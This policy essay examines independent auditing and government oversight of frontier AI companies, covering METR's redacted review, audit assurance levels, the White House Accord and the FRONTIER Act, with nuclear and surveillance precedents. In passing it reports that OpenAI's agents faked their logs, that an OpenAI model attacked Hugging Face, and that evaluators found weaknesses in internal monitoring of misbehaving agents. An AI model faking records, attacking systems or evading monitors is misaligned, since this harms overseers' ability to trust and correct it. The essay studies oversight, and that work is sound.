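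METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain. Another expert might therefore interpret that evidence differently, but the public cannot see it and so cannot judge who is right.

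The review based on the least evidence had no redactions, and the one based on the most evidence was the most heavily redacted. A reviewer who learns few secrets has little to redact, so readers should check what the reviewer saw before taking an unredacted review as a sign of openness.

Anthropic's reason for these redactions is mainly commercial, although helping competitors speed up could also make the technology more dangerous. Both concerns weaken with time. Figures on how much AI sped up research in October 2026 will probably be of little use to a competitor two years later, so Anthropic could promise to release them then.

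Earlier in the year, METR had agreed to weaker terms for a joint assessment of several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that any participant could withdraw partway through for any reason. Participants could also redact information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it admits was subjective. METR also left out some interesting supporting details without telling readers where. The November arrangement, under which METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, is much better.

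In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, says that if evaluators investigate a company and publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was rigorous or friendly. Published evidence would let other scientists assess the evaluators and make it harder for companies to get away with choosing lenient ones.

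Cotra also wants companies to learn from one another's safety methods, and points out that they do so mainly through public documents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's redactions, which are meant to keep information from competitors. The two aims are compatible for some evidence, such as how a company monitors its models, but they conflict when evidence about risk also shows how to build a stronger model, as evidence about automated research often does.

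### The proposal for frontier AI audits

A company can set different terms for every review because there is no standard to follow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes one. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

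The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would examine the whole company as well as individual models, because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released, and a good test result means little if managers ignore it.

Since audits can differ greatly in depth, the proposal sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

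| Level | What the audit offers | When |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Now, as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | Soon, for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | Not yet feasible |
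| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice before METR did its more extensive work in October. That work probably went beyond AAL-1 on the one subject it examined, but it did not cover the whole company.

Auditors would get access to staff, model internals, training processes, and records of computing use and governance, with more access at higher audit levels. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team might read it at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could summarise documents that the company will not show to anyone, though the auditor would have to trust the summary. The full audit report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or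 a redacted version.

The reviewers would state the assumptions behind every conclusion, and a conclusion would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true. This matters for AI companies because a new model or a change to the network can make a correct audit misleading within days. The company could correct factual errors before publication but could not influence the conclusions.

Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit if audits became standard. That is a reason to examine who would supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government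 would approve the body's standards.

Cotra has a more basic objection, that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an auditor would have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra would therefore put investigation before verification. This seems right for loss of control, but the lack of a standard is less of a problem for security, where RAND and others have already described good protection in some detail.

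### One security claim at two levels

Suppose a company claims that its model weights are protected against organised crime, which is roughly what RAND's SL3 requires. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels in general terms, but an audit of this claim might look like this:

| What the auditor asks | At AAL-1 | At AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the weights? | Reads the company's list of copies | Searches storage systems and suppliers' systems for copies missing from the list |
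| Who can reach them? | Reads the access policy and some records the company has selected | Takes a random sample from the complete records |
| Do the defences work? | Reads the company's latest test report | Hires a team to attack the system and chooses what it attacks |
| Does the company fix known faults? | Asks the head of security | Reads repair records and board minutes, and interviews engineers in private |

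What an audit finds depends heavily on who picks the sample. Suppose 1,000 accounts can reach the systems that hold the model weights, and 20 of them belong to people who should have lost access. An auditor who checks 60 accounts at random has about a 71% chance of finding at least one of the 20. With 150 accounts, the chance rises to about 96%. If the company picks the accounts, it can screen them first, and the auditor could check 500 without finding any of the 20.

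At AAL-1, the auditor could conclude that the controls the company describes should stop a criminal gang from stealing one model's weights, if they work as claimed. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that the controls were in place across the company on a certain date and that a skilled team had failed to get past them. The second conclusion would be much more useful to an insurer or a government customer, and neither would show an attacker how the network is laid out.

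The April breach through Anthropic's contractors shows why it is worth the extra effort to include suppliers in an audit. An audit of Anthropic's main systems alone could easily have missed that route. But nobody took any model weights, so a claim that the weights were protected could have been true throughout the breach. Auditors therefore have to check both whether a claim is true and whether it covers the danger that customers care about.

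Even AAL-2 would not reveal a copy of the weights that a company kept on a machine it never mentioned, and neither would testing models in sealed hardware.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has encouraged outside audits without adopting standards like these. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord does not require anyone to publish the results and has no penalty for breaking the pledge.

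The word "or" in that pledge gives companies wide discretion. An evaluator can test a finished model for two weeks without learning anything about the company's security or its decisions, whereas an auditor, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, would examine both. A signatory could hire a small firm to run a few tests, withhold the report and still fulfil the pledge.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR evaluators had moved into the company's offices and could publish their conclusions without a veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) added that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both descriptions are accurate, but three weeks later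 the redactions were found to cover most of the best evidence.

Anthropic also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. The accord was only partly responsible for this, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already promised to embed outside evaluators by mid-September, about two weeks before the signing.

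OpenAI let a METR employee and one from Redwood Research spend three weeks trying to defeat the system it uses to watch for misbehaving AI agents inside the company. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, which dates the result 22 October. The list shows no assessment of any other company between the signing of the accord and 5 November.

Other signatories may have hired other auditors, since five weeks is a short time and the accord lets them keep this private. The public therefore cannot tell whether a company has quietly kept its pledge or done nothing. Each signatory could fix this by publishing the name of its auditor, the subject of the audit and its expected end date.

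### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An audit helps only if somebody acts on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that AI companies act on audits. Casper also contributed to the auditing proposal.

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 of these as bad news about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. They then applied stricter criteria for significant risk, which 179 findings met, and searched for each company's response.

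A response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, counted only if it was specific and in proportion to the problem. The company also had to document it publicly and link it explicitly to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case led to binding action.

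Companies may have acted on some of the 154 findings (86% of the total) in ways these figures do not capture. A company might fix a fault quietly, or credit its own engineers with the discovery. The figures also exclude useful responses that are not new safeguards, such as Anthropic's correction of its 2025 report after questions from METR. But quiet repairs would have to be very common to change the overall conclusion. Even if companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 would remain, or 43%.

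The result is also bad for companies that did respond. If a company fixes a fault and says nothing, outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that left the fault in place, and other developers with the same fault learn nothing from the repair.

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal rules on access, response, repair, verification and follow-up would make companies more consistent. One simple version would give a company 60 days to respond publicly to each significant finding by describing a fix, giving a date for one, or explaining why it disagrees. The evaluator would then test any fix and publish whether it worked. If the details were dangerous to publish, the company could send them to the evaluator alone and tell the public only which of the three responses it had given.

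A reviewer also has to produce findings that a company can answer. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published five days before the accord, addressed how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that leading companies had promised them access to their operations. The distinction in its title is a good one, because a building pass and an internal network account allow an evaluator to gather evidence, but the evaluator still has to decide what would prove the company wrong and look for it.

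METR's record illustrates that greater access does not always produce better evidence. In 2025 it had permission to interview employees privately, but one interview produced very little evidence. Its follow-up question about chain-of-thought training required only a written reply, and that reply led to a correction in the report. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in the EconoTimes article that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests are especially valuable when most of the evidence is secret, because a second reviewer with the same access can run them again to check the first reviewer's findings.

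### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor who needs a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. In accounting the dependence is mostly financial, since companies pay their own auditors. METR, by contrast, assessed Mythos 5.1 without pay, and by August it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can probably survive without any one company's money. But according to METR's website, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access to their models and tokens to run them. METR uses these for its research as well as its evaluations, so even a company that has never paid METR could hurt it badly by withdrawing them.

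Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that under the same rules METR might have to withdraw from Anthropic's case altogether.

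Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot remove its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

The charge that METR is too friendly to be useful is less convincing. METR publicly doubted whether Anthropic had stayed below its own threshold, found several new weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring in March, and reported that OpenAI's agents had faked their logs. An auditor captured by the companies would probably have avoided some of these criticisms. Outsiders can't know, however, which criticisms METR softened or never made, and even an honest reviewer may give friends the benefit of the doubt.

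Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contracts, so that a company could not shop around for the auditor offering the easiest terms. People moving between AI companies and auditors would face a cooling-off period. They also want urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and the body that supervises auditors could assign one to each company, so that no company would choose its auditor or pay it directly. A minimum contract of two or three years, which the company could end only for serious misconduct, would help with auditors' access.

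Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say in who reviews the company's risk reports, which partly substitutes for having someone outside the company choose the reviewers. This is better than leaving the choice to the executives whose work is under review, but the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance structure, and no other company has to adopt a similar arrangement.

### Scarce experts and shared secrets

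Some of these remedies worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. The people best able to audit a frontier laboratory are mostly those who have worked in one, and there are few of them. A long cooling-off period would exclude some of the best candidates for years, and strict rules on friendship would exclude more. The EU's Code of Practice already makes an exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

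METR's six people inside Anthropic have to keep track of a company whose staff and AI agents change its systems every day. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia, so that one group could bring in a specialist in biology or network security from another. Security audits could probably grow fastest, because many firms already test corporate networks and would only need to learn what is unusual about protecting model weights. Federally funded research centres could also supply staff with few ties to the laboratories, and they could check the classified US test as well.

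Auditing fewer risks more thoroughly may also be sensible. If only 50 qualified people were available for six companies, covering all four risk categories in the proposal would leave about two people per category at each company. They might achieve more by examining the security of model weights at all six companies one year and internal use of unreleased models the next.

Each additional reviewer is another person who could leak a secret or lose a laptop containing one. An auditor that works for five laboratories may hold sensitive material from all of them, which would make it an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by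 mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its security spending.

These incidents suggest that auditors should meet a security standard themselves and keep as little of a client's material as possible. They are not an argument against outside review. Anthropic has had worse incidents and still shares the full text of its security roadmap with every full-time employee, so six more readers add little to the risk.

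Anthropic's arrangement goes some way towards this. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, so less of the confidential material has to leave the building. But a company that owns the laptops can see what its auditors read and search for, and may guess what they will criticise before they have finished. Private auditors could ask for the same right as EU inspectors to have such logging switched off. Alternatively, they could ask for the logs to go only to the company's board or an outside custodian, to be kept in case somebody later suspects a leak.

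## Oversight of secret programmes by legislators, inspectors and courts

Anthropic can end METR's access to its offices at any time, but the owner of an American nuclear power plant cannot turn away federal inspectors, who stage mock attacks on the plant and report the guards' performance to Congress. The public learns the results only in outline, and it learns even less about surveillance by US intelligence agencies, which legislators, judges and inspectors supervise largely in secret. Both systems of oversight are decades old and have some well-documented failures, so they are useful for judging the bills on frontier AI that Congress members and companies drafted in 2026.

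### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, requires every plant to defend itself against a "design-basis threat", a defined set of attackers, equipment and tactics. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how its inspectors test this every three years. They study the site and rehearse attacks on a mock-up. Then, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, they write scenarios aimed at the plant's possible weaknesses. In the exercise, a mock force tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One group of guards fights back with simulated weapons while another keeps guarding the plant.

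Since the terrorist attacks of 2001, the NRC has kept the details of its security findings from the public, because they would show a real attacker where to strike. But it has to report to Congress every year, in unclassified form and, if needed, in classified form. When the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) sent committee leaders its report for 2025, it had nothing classified to tell them. It put the details of each finding in an enclosure marked "Official Use Only", a weaker restriction than classification, and published the rest:

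| Public results for 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Security inspections | 162 |
| Findings of very low significance | 62 |
| More serious findings | 2 |
| Mock attacks carried out | 33 |
| Defence effective | 30 |
| Defence marginal | 1 |
| Defence ineffective | 2 |

The public version also sorts the findings by subject. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants, which shows where the industry is weakest without helping an attacker choose a plant. The NRC's website shows whether each plant has a finding above the lowest grade, but not what the problem was.

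The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make a nuclear plant fix a security weakness without revealing the weakness to the public. Until the plant corrects the weakness, it must compensate, for example with extra armed guards. In serious cases, the NRC can order the plant to shut down.

These totals are less useful for judging whether the inspectors are doing a good job. Plants failed eight mock attacks between 2018 and 2025, and the NRC gave every resulting finding its lowest grade, "very low" significance. There may be good reasons for this, but they are in documents that only officials and committees can read.

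The number of findings also fell by 48% in 2025, from about 123 to 64. Inspections fell by only 10%, partly because of a government shutdown, so inspectors found about 0.4 problems per inspection, down from almost 0.7. Plants may have become more secure, or inspectors may have looked at less, because in June 2025 the NRC told them to check only the minimum sample unless a plant performed badly. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

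The programme is also about to become less independent. The NRC plans to stop running the mock attacks after 2028 and instead watch a single exercise that each plant conducts itself. A company that plans the attack on its own plant can avoid the weaknesses it already knows about, so the number of failures might fall even if no plant became safer.

### The programme the overseers knew about

The House and Senate set up permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s, after investigations exposed serious abuses by the intelligence agencies. The law requires the president to keep these committees "fully and currently informed". In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges consider the government's surveillance requests. They meet in secret, and for decades they usually heard only from the government.

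After September 2001 the NSA began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The surveillance court first approved the programme in 2006 and renewed its approval about every 90 days. The intelligence committees also knew about it. The public found out in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' records.

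Three months earlier, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, had publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but could not say so without revealing classified information. A legislator in this position can press officials in private but cannot persuade voters, or even most colleagues, that anything is wrong.

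The court relied on the government to describe its own conduct. In early 2009 the Justice Department told it that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, although only 1,935 of them met the standard of suspicion the judges had set. By then the court had been approving the programme for more than two years. It had no staff inside the NSA who might have noticed the violation sooner.

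Ordinary courts could do little while the programme was secret. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. Snowden's leak allowed the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, to show that the NSA had its records. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the government relied on had never authorised the programme. Congress voted the next month to end bulk collection.

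Someone harmed by a frontier model could face the same difficulty. If a secret government test had wrongly cleared the model, the victim could not ask a court to examine the test without knowing it had happened. A public notice that the test took place would be enough to start with, without a leak.

### Outsiders who can see the secrets

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose five members have security clearances, did some of the checking that the committees and the court had not. It examined the classified evidence on the telephone-records programme, which officials had defended as an important protection against terrorism. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Most of its members also concluded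 that the programme lacked a sound legal basis.

In July 2014 the board reported on another programme, under which the NSA collects foreigners' communications from American companies. To explain how the programme worked, the board asked the intelligence agencies to declassify facts about it, and they released more than 100. This time the board found the core of the programme lawful and valuable. Officials therefore stood to gain from the disclosure, because the public had more reason to believe a favourable verdict from a body that had just criticised a different programme.

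The board could only ask for facts to be released, and its conclusions were not binding. It also depended on the president's tolerance. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. That left one member, too few for a quorum, so the board could no longer issue official reports. A similar board for AI would need a rule that lets its remaining members or staff finish and publish work already under way.

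In 2015 Congress addressed the one-sided hearings by requiring the surveillance court to name at least five outsiders who could advise it. The judges normally appoint one when a request raises a new or significant legal question, and the adviser may argue for privacy and civil liberties. This is a real improvement, but it does little about routine requests that contain false or incomplete facts. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four requests to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in those requests.

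Inspectors general work inside government agencies but report to both Congress and the agency's head. They are generally entitled to see all of their agency's records, including classified ones, and they publish what they can. The report on the Page case ran to more than 400 pages, with fairly few redactions. The inspector general then checked 29 other surveillance requests. Four had no supporting file, and the other 25 contained apparent errors. The inspector general's staff found these errors by comparing the requests with the files behind them, which the judges had not seen.

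The inspectors general of the NSA and the Commerce Department could examine the classified AI benchmark and the department's tests of frontier models without any new law. They could tell the public whether officials had followed their own rules and treated companies consistently. However, the defence secretary can stop an inquiry to protect national security, and Congress must then be told why. The president can also dismiss an inspector general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those who sued.

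The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, is harder to pressure because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove them. Its staff can hold security clearances, and they often publish unclassified versions of their classified reports. In 2018, for example, the GAO reported that military testers had found serious cybersecurity flaws in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. The report alarmed Congress but was of little help to attackers because it didn't name the systems.

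Intelligence agencies have long resisted inquiries from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and the president can block the GAO from suing for records about foreign intelligence. The GAO also has no general right to inspect private companies. It could probably find out how the Commerce Department tests AI models, but it would need a contract or a new law to examine how Anthropic does.

### The senators' letter

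On 3 August 2026, the day the White House announced that its review framework was finished, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials asking them to explain the policy within 30 days. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. One of them, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The request for the basic rules therefore came partly from a senator whose job includes reading government secrets.

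Senator Schiff's office published the letter, which contains nine questions. Most concern the standards for restricting a model, the officials who decide, their legal powers and how a company can respond. None of these should need a classified answer. The senators also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and whether the government's actions so far might drive customers to Chinese models. An honest reply to the last question might draw on intelligence, which the annex was meant to hold.

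The senators' most searching question was what law permits officials to tell a company to change its model, whether formally or in conversation, and to mention that an export control could follow if it refuses. They also asked how officials record such demands, given the laws on federal records and freedom of information. If nobody writes a demand down, an inspector general has no file to check and a court has no order to review.

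The deadline passed in early September. Officials may have told the senators something in private, but they had not published the framework by November and were still resisting a lawsuit to obtain it. The senators had little leverage because their letter was only a request. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party normally controls that power, and all five signatories belonged to the minority.

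Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, also raised questions about federal oversight of models that companies have not released, in a letter to the Treasury secretary on 5 August (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). He cited an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face and noted that it took several days to identify the model as responsible.

### What the bills would give overseers

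Members of Congress had already begun drafting a more permanent response. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party.

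| Proposal | What overseers would get | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Confidential incident reports and audits by licensed outside organisations | Discussion draft, June |
| FRONTIER Act | Similar reports and audits, copies of emergency orders, and a yearly GAO report on the auditors | Introduced in July, still in House committee in September |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Notice to congressional leaders and committees when the Commerce Department receives a report of a serious incident | Proposed, as of August |
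| Warner's AI safety bill | Mandatory safety reviews | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, who would not need a licence | Leaked in October, with revisions promised |

The Great American AI Act would have made CAISI a permanent statutory body. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that CAISI would also have licensed the outside auditors, and that industry complained about "aggressive" audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the Act's transparency reports largely matched those in recent state laws. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act as still mainly about visibility, but with "a big stick attached", the power to issue emergency orders.

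The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fix the worst gap in California's incident law. Companies would have to report unauthorised access to model weights even if nobody was hurt, as well as any loss of control over a model. They would report to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident had occurred.

Congress would see much less, because from 2028 the under secretary would send it a yearly report with anonymised totals. The committees might not learn which laboratory had lost its weights. The committees that oversee the NRC, by contrast, receive a restricted enclosure with the details of every finding. The bill and the AI Incident Reporting Act would work better together than alone because the Act, as De Mooy notes, would require notice to Congress after each report of a serious incident.

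The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to report at least every six months. The verifier would send each report to the under secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not withhold it. The company would then publish a redacted copy within 30 days and explain its redactions. If the under secretary or a federal or state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the under secretary would have to review it and could read the original. Members of Congress and the public could not demand such a review, and the under secretary's copies would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

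The GAO would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the AI industry. These reports would be useful, but the bill does not tell the GAO to check individual audits or the under secretary's own work. If verifiers missed a serious danger, the GAO might report only that the market for verification was healthy. Courts could do little either, because the bill would shield licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

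### Emergency orders and the courts

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. To continue the suspension, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order. The final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings.

Within three days of any such order, the House and Senate judiciary committees and the two committees that oversee commerce would receive a copy and the reasons for it, unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. This is roughly what the senators asked for in August, except that it would arrive automatically. The intelligence committees, which have the most experience with classified evidence, are not included and should be.

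The secretary would have to publish final orders, but not provisional ones. The June suspension of Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, so a similar provisional order could end before the duty to publish applied. The public would get the written reasons, possibly redacted, if the secretary rescinded the order, but might get nothing from the government if it lapsed. Requiring publication of provisional orders within a week, with the same redactions, would close this gap.

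The developer could demand a hearing and see all the information behind the order. However, it could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final one was issued, except to argue that the law was unconstitutional. A mistaken suspension could therefore last more than six weeks before a judge considered it.

Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would let the government block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. That would protect developers well, but a judge might need days to understand the evidence, and anyone with an account could use the model in the meantime. The Next Web also reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws.

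A compromise could follow surveillance law, which lets the attorney general start monitoring someone at once in an emergency but requires an application to the surveillance court within seven days. The commerce secretary could likewise suspend a model immediately and then have a week to justify the suspension to a judge, who could read classified evidence in private and appoint a cleared outside adviser. The surveillance court sits without the person being monitored, but in a case about an AI model the absent party would be the public. The developer would argue for release, and officials might agree to a weak settlement, so the adviser should be free to argue that the model was still too dangerous.

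The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office confirms that the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. States could still enforce general laws, so California's existing lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive. But no state could impose stricter reporting or audits of its own, even if the under secretary proved too lenient.

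### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn. LegiScan (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had received it on 23 July. In the Senate, a Republican objection blocked Warner's bill, and Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would keep pressing for it. Separate talks between the parties had stalled by the same day. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

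### How far the precedents carry over

The NRC's power over a nuclear plant begins with the licence the plant needs to operate. Frontier AI developers need no licence. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register, but they would only have to file a form and pay a fee, and the under secretary could not refuse to register a company because its security was poor. Emergency orders would partly make up for this, but only when a catastrophe was imminent, whereas the NRC can act on a security fault such as a broken fence.

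A plant also changes slowly enough for the results of a full test every three years to stay useful. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, so a test of one model's abilities can be out of date within months. The FRONTIER Act deals with this fairly well, because a verifier that decided an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to report that to the under secretary and the company.

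The nuclear precedent fits the protection of model weights better than the testing of models, because buildings, staff and access rules usually change less than models do. Government testers could check that protection by placing a harmless file of the same size among a laboratory's weights and trying to copy it out unnoticed. The laboratory would get the full findings, a congressional committee would get the details in a restricted enclosure, and the public would get the totals.

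Those totals would conceal less about AI laboratories than they do about nuclear plants. In 2025 the NRC tested 17 power plants and a fuel facility, so a reader who learns that two exercises went badly cannot easily guess where. If testers attacked six laboratories and two failed, a thief who chose one at random would have a one-in-three chance of finding a weak one, and gossip would improve those odds. Officials could combine two or three years of results, publish them after the laboratories had fixed the problems, and give Congress the current results.

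Expertise is the hardest part of existing oversight to copy for AI. The NRC can borrow soldiers because the government already has people who know how to attack a building, and the NSA could similarly supply people who know how to break into a network. But most of the people who understand a new model work for its developer, and the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. Until there are more independent experts, an overseer with the right to see everything may still miss important information, as the surveillance court did when it approved requests without seeing the files behind them.

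The surveillance precedent applies most directly to the government's own work on frontier AI. The NSA's classified benchmark is an intelligence agency's programme, so the intelligence committees can already ask to see the test, the threshold and the results. They could hire a few cleared AI specialists to check these and publish a short statement on whether the test was sound. Wyden's experience shows why the statement matters. If the committees found a serious flaw but had agreed to keep it secret, the officials who wrote the test could probably wait for them to lose interest.
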